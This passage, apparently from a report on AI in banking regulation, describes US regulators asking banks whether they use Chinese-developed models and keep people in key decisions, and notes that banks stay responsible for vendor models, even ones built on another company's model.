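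American regulators have also begun asking banks whether they use Chinese-developed models and whether people still take part in key decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The OCC says a bank remains responsible for a model it gets from a vendor. Greenberg Traurig points out that this holds even when the vendor has built its product on a model from another company, with which the bank has no contract, and the bank may not know it is using that model.
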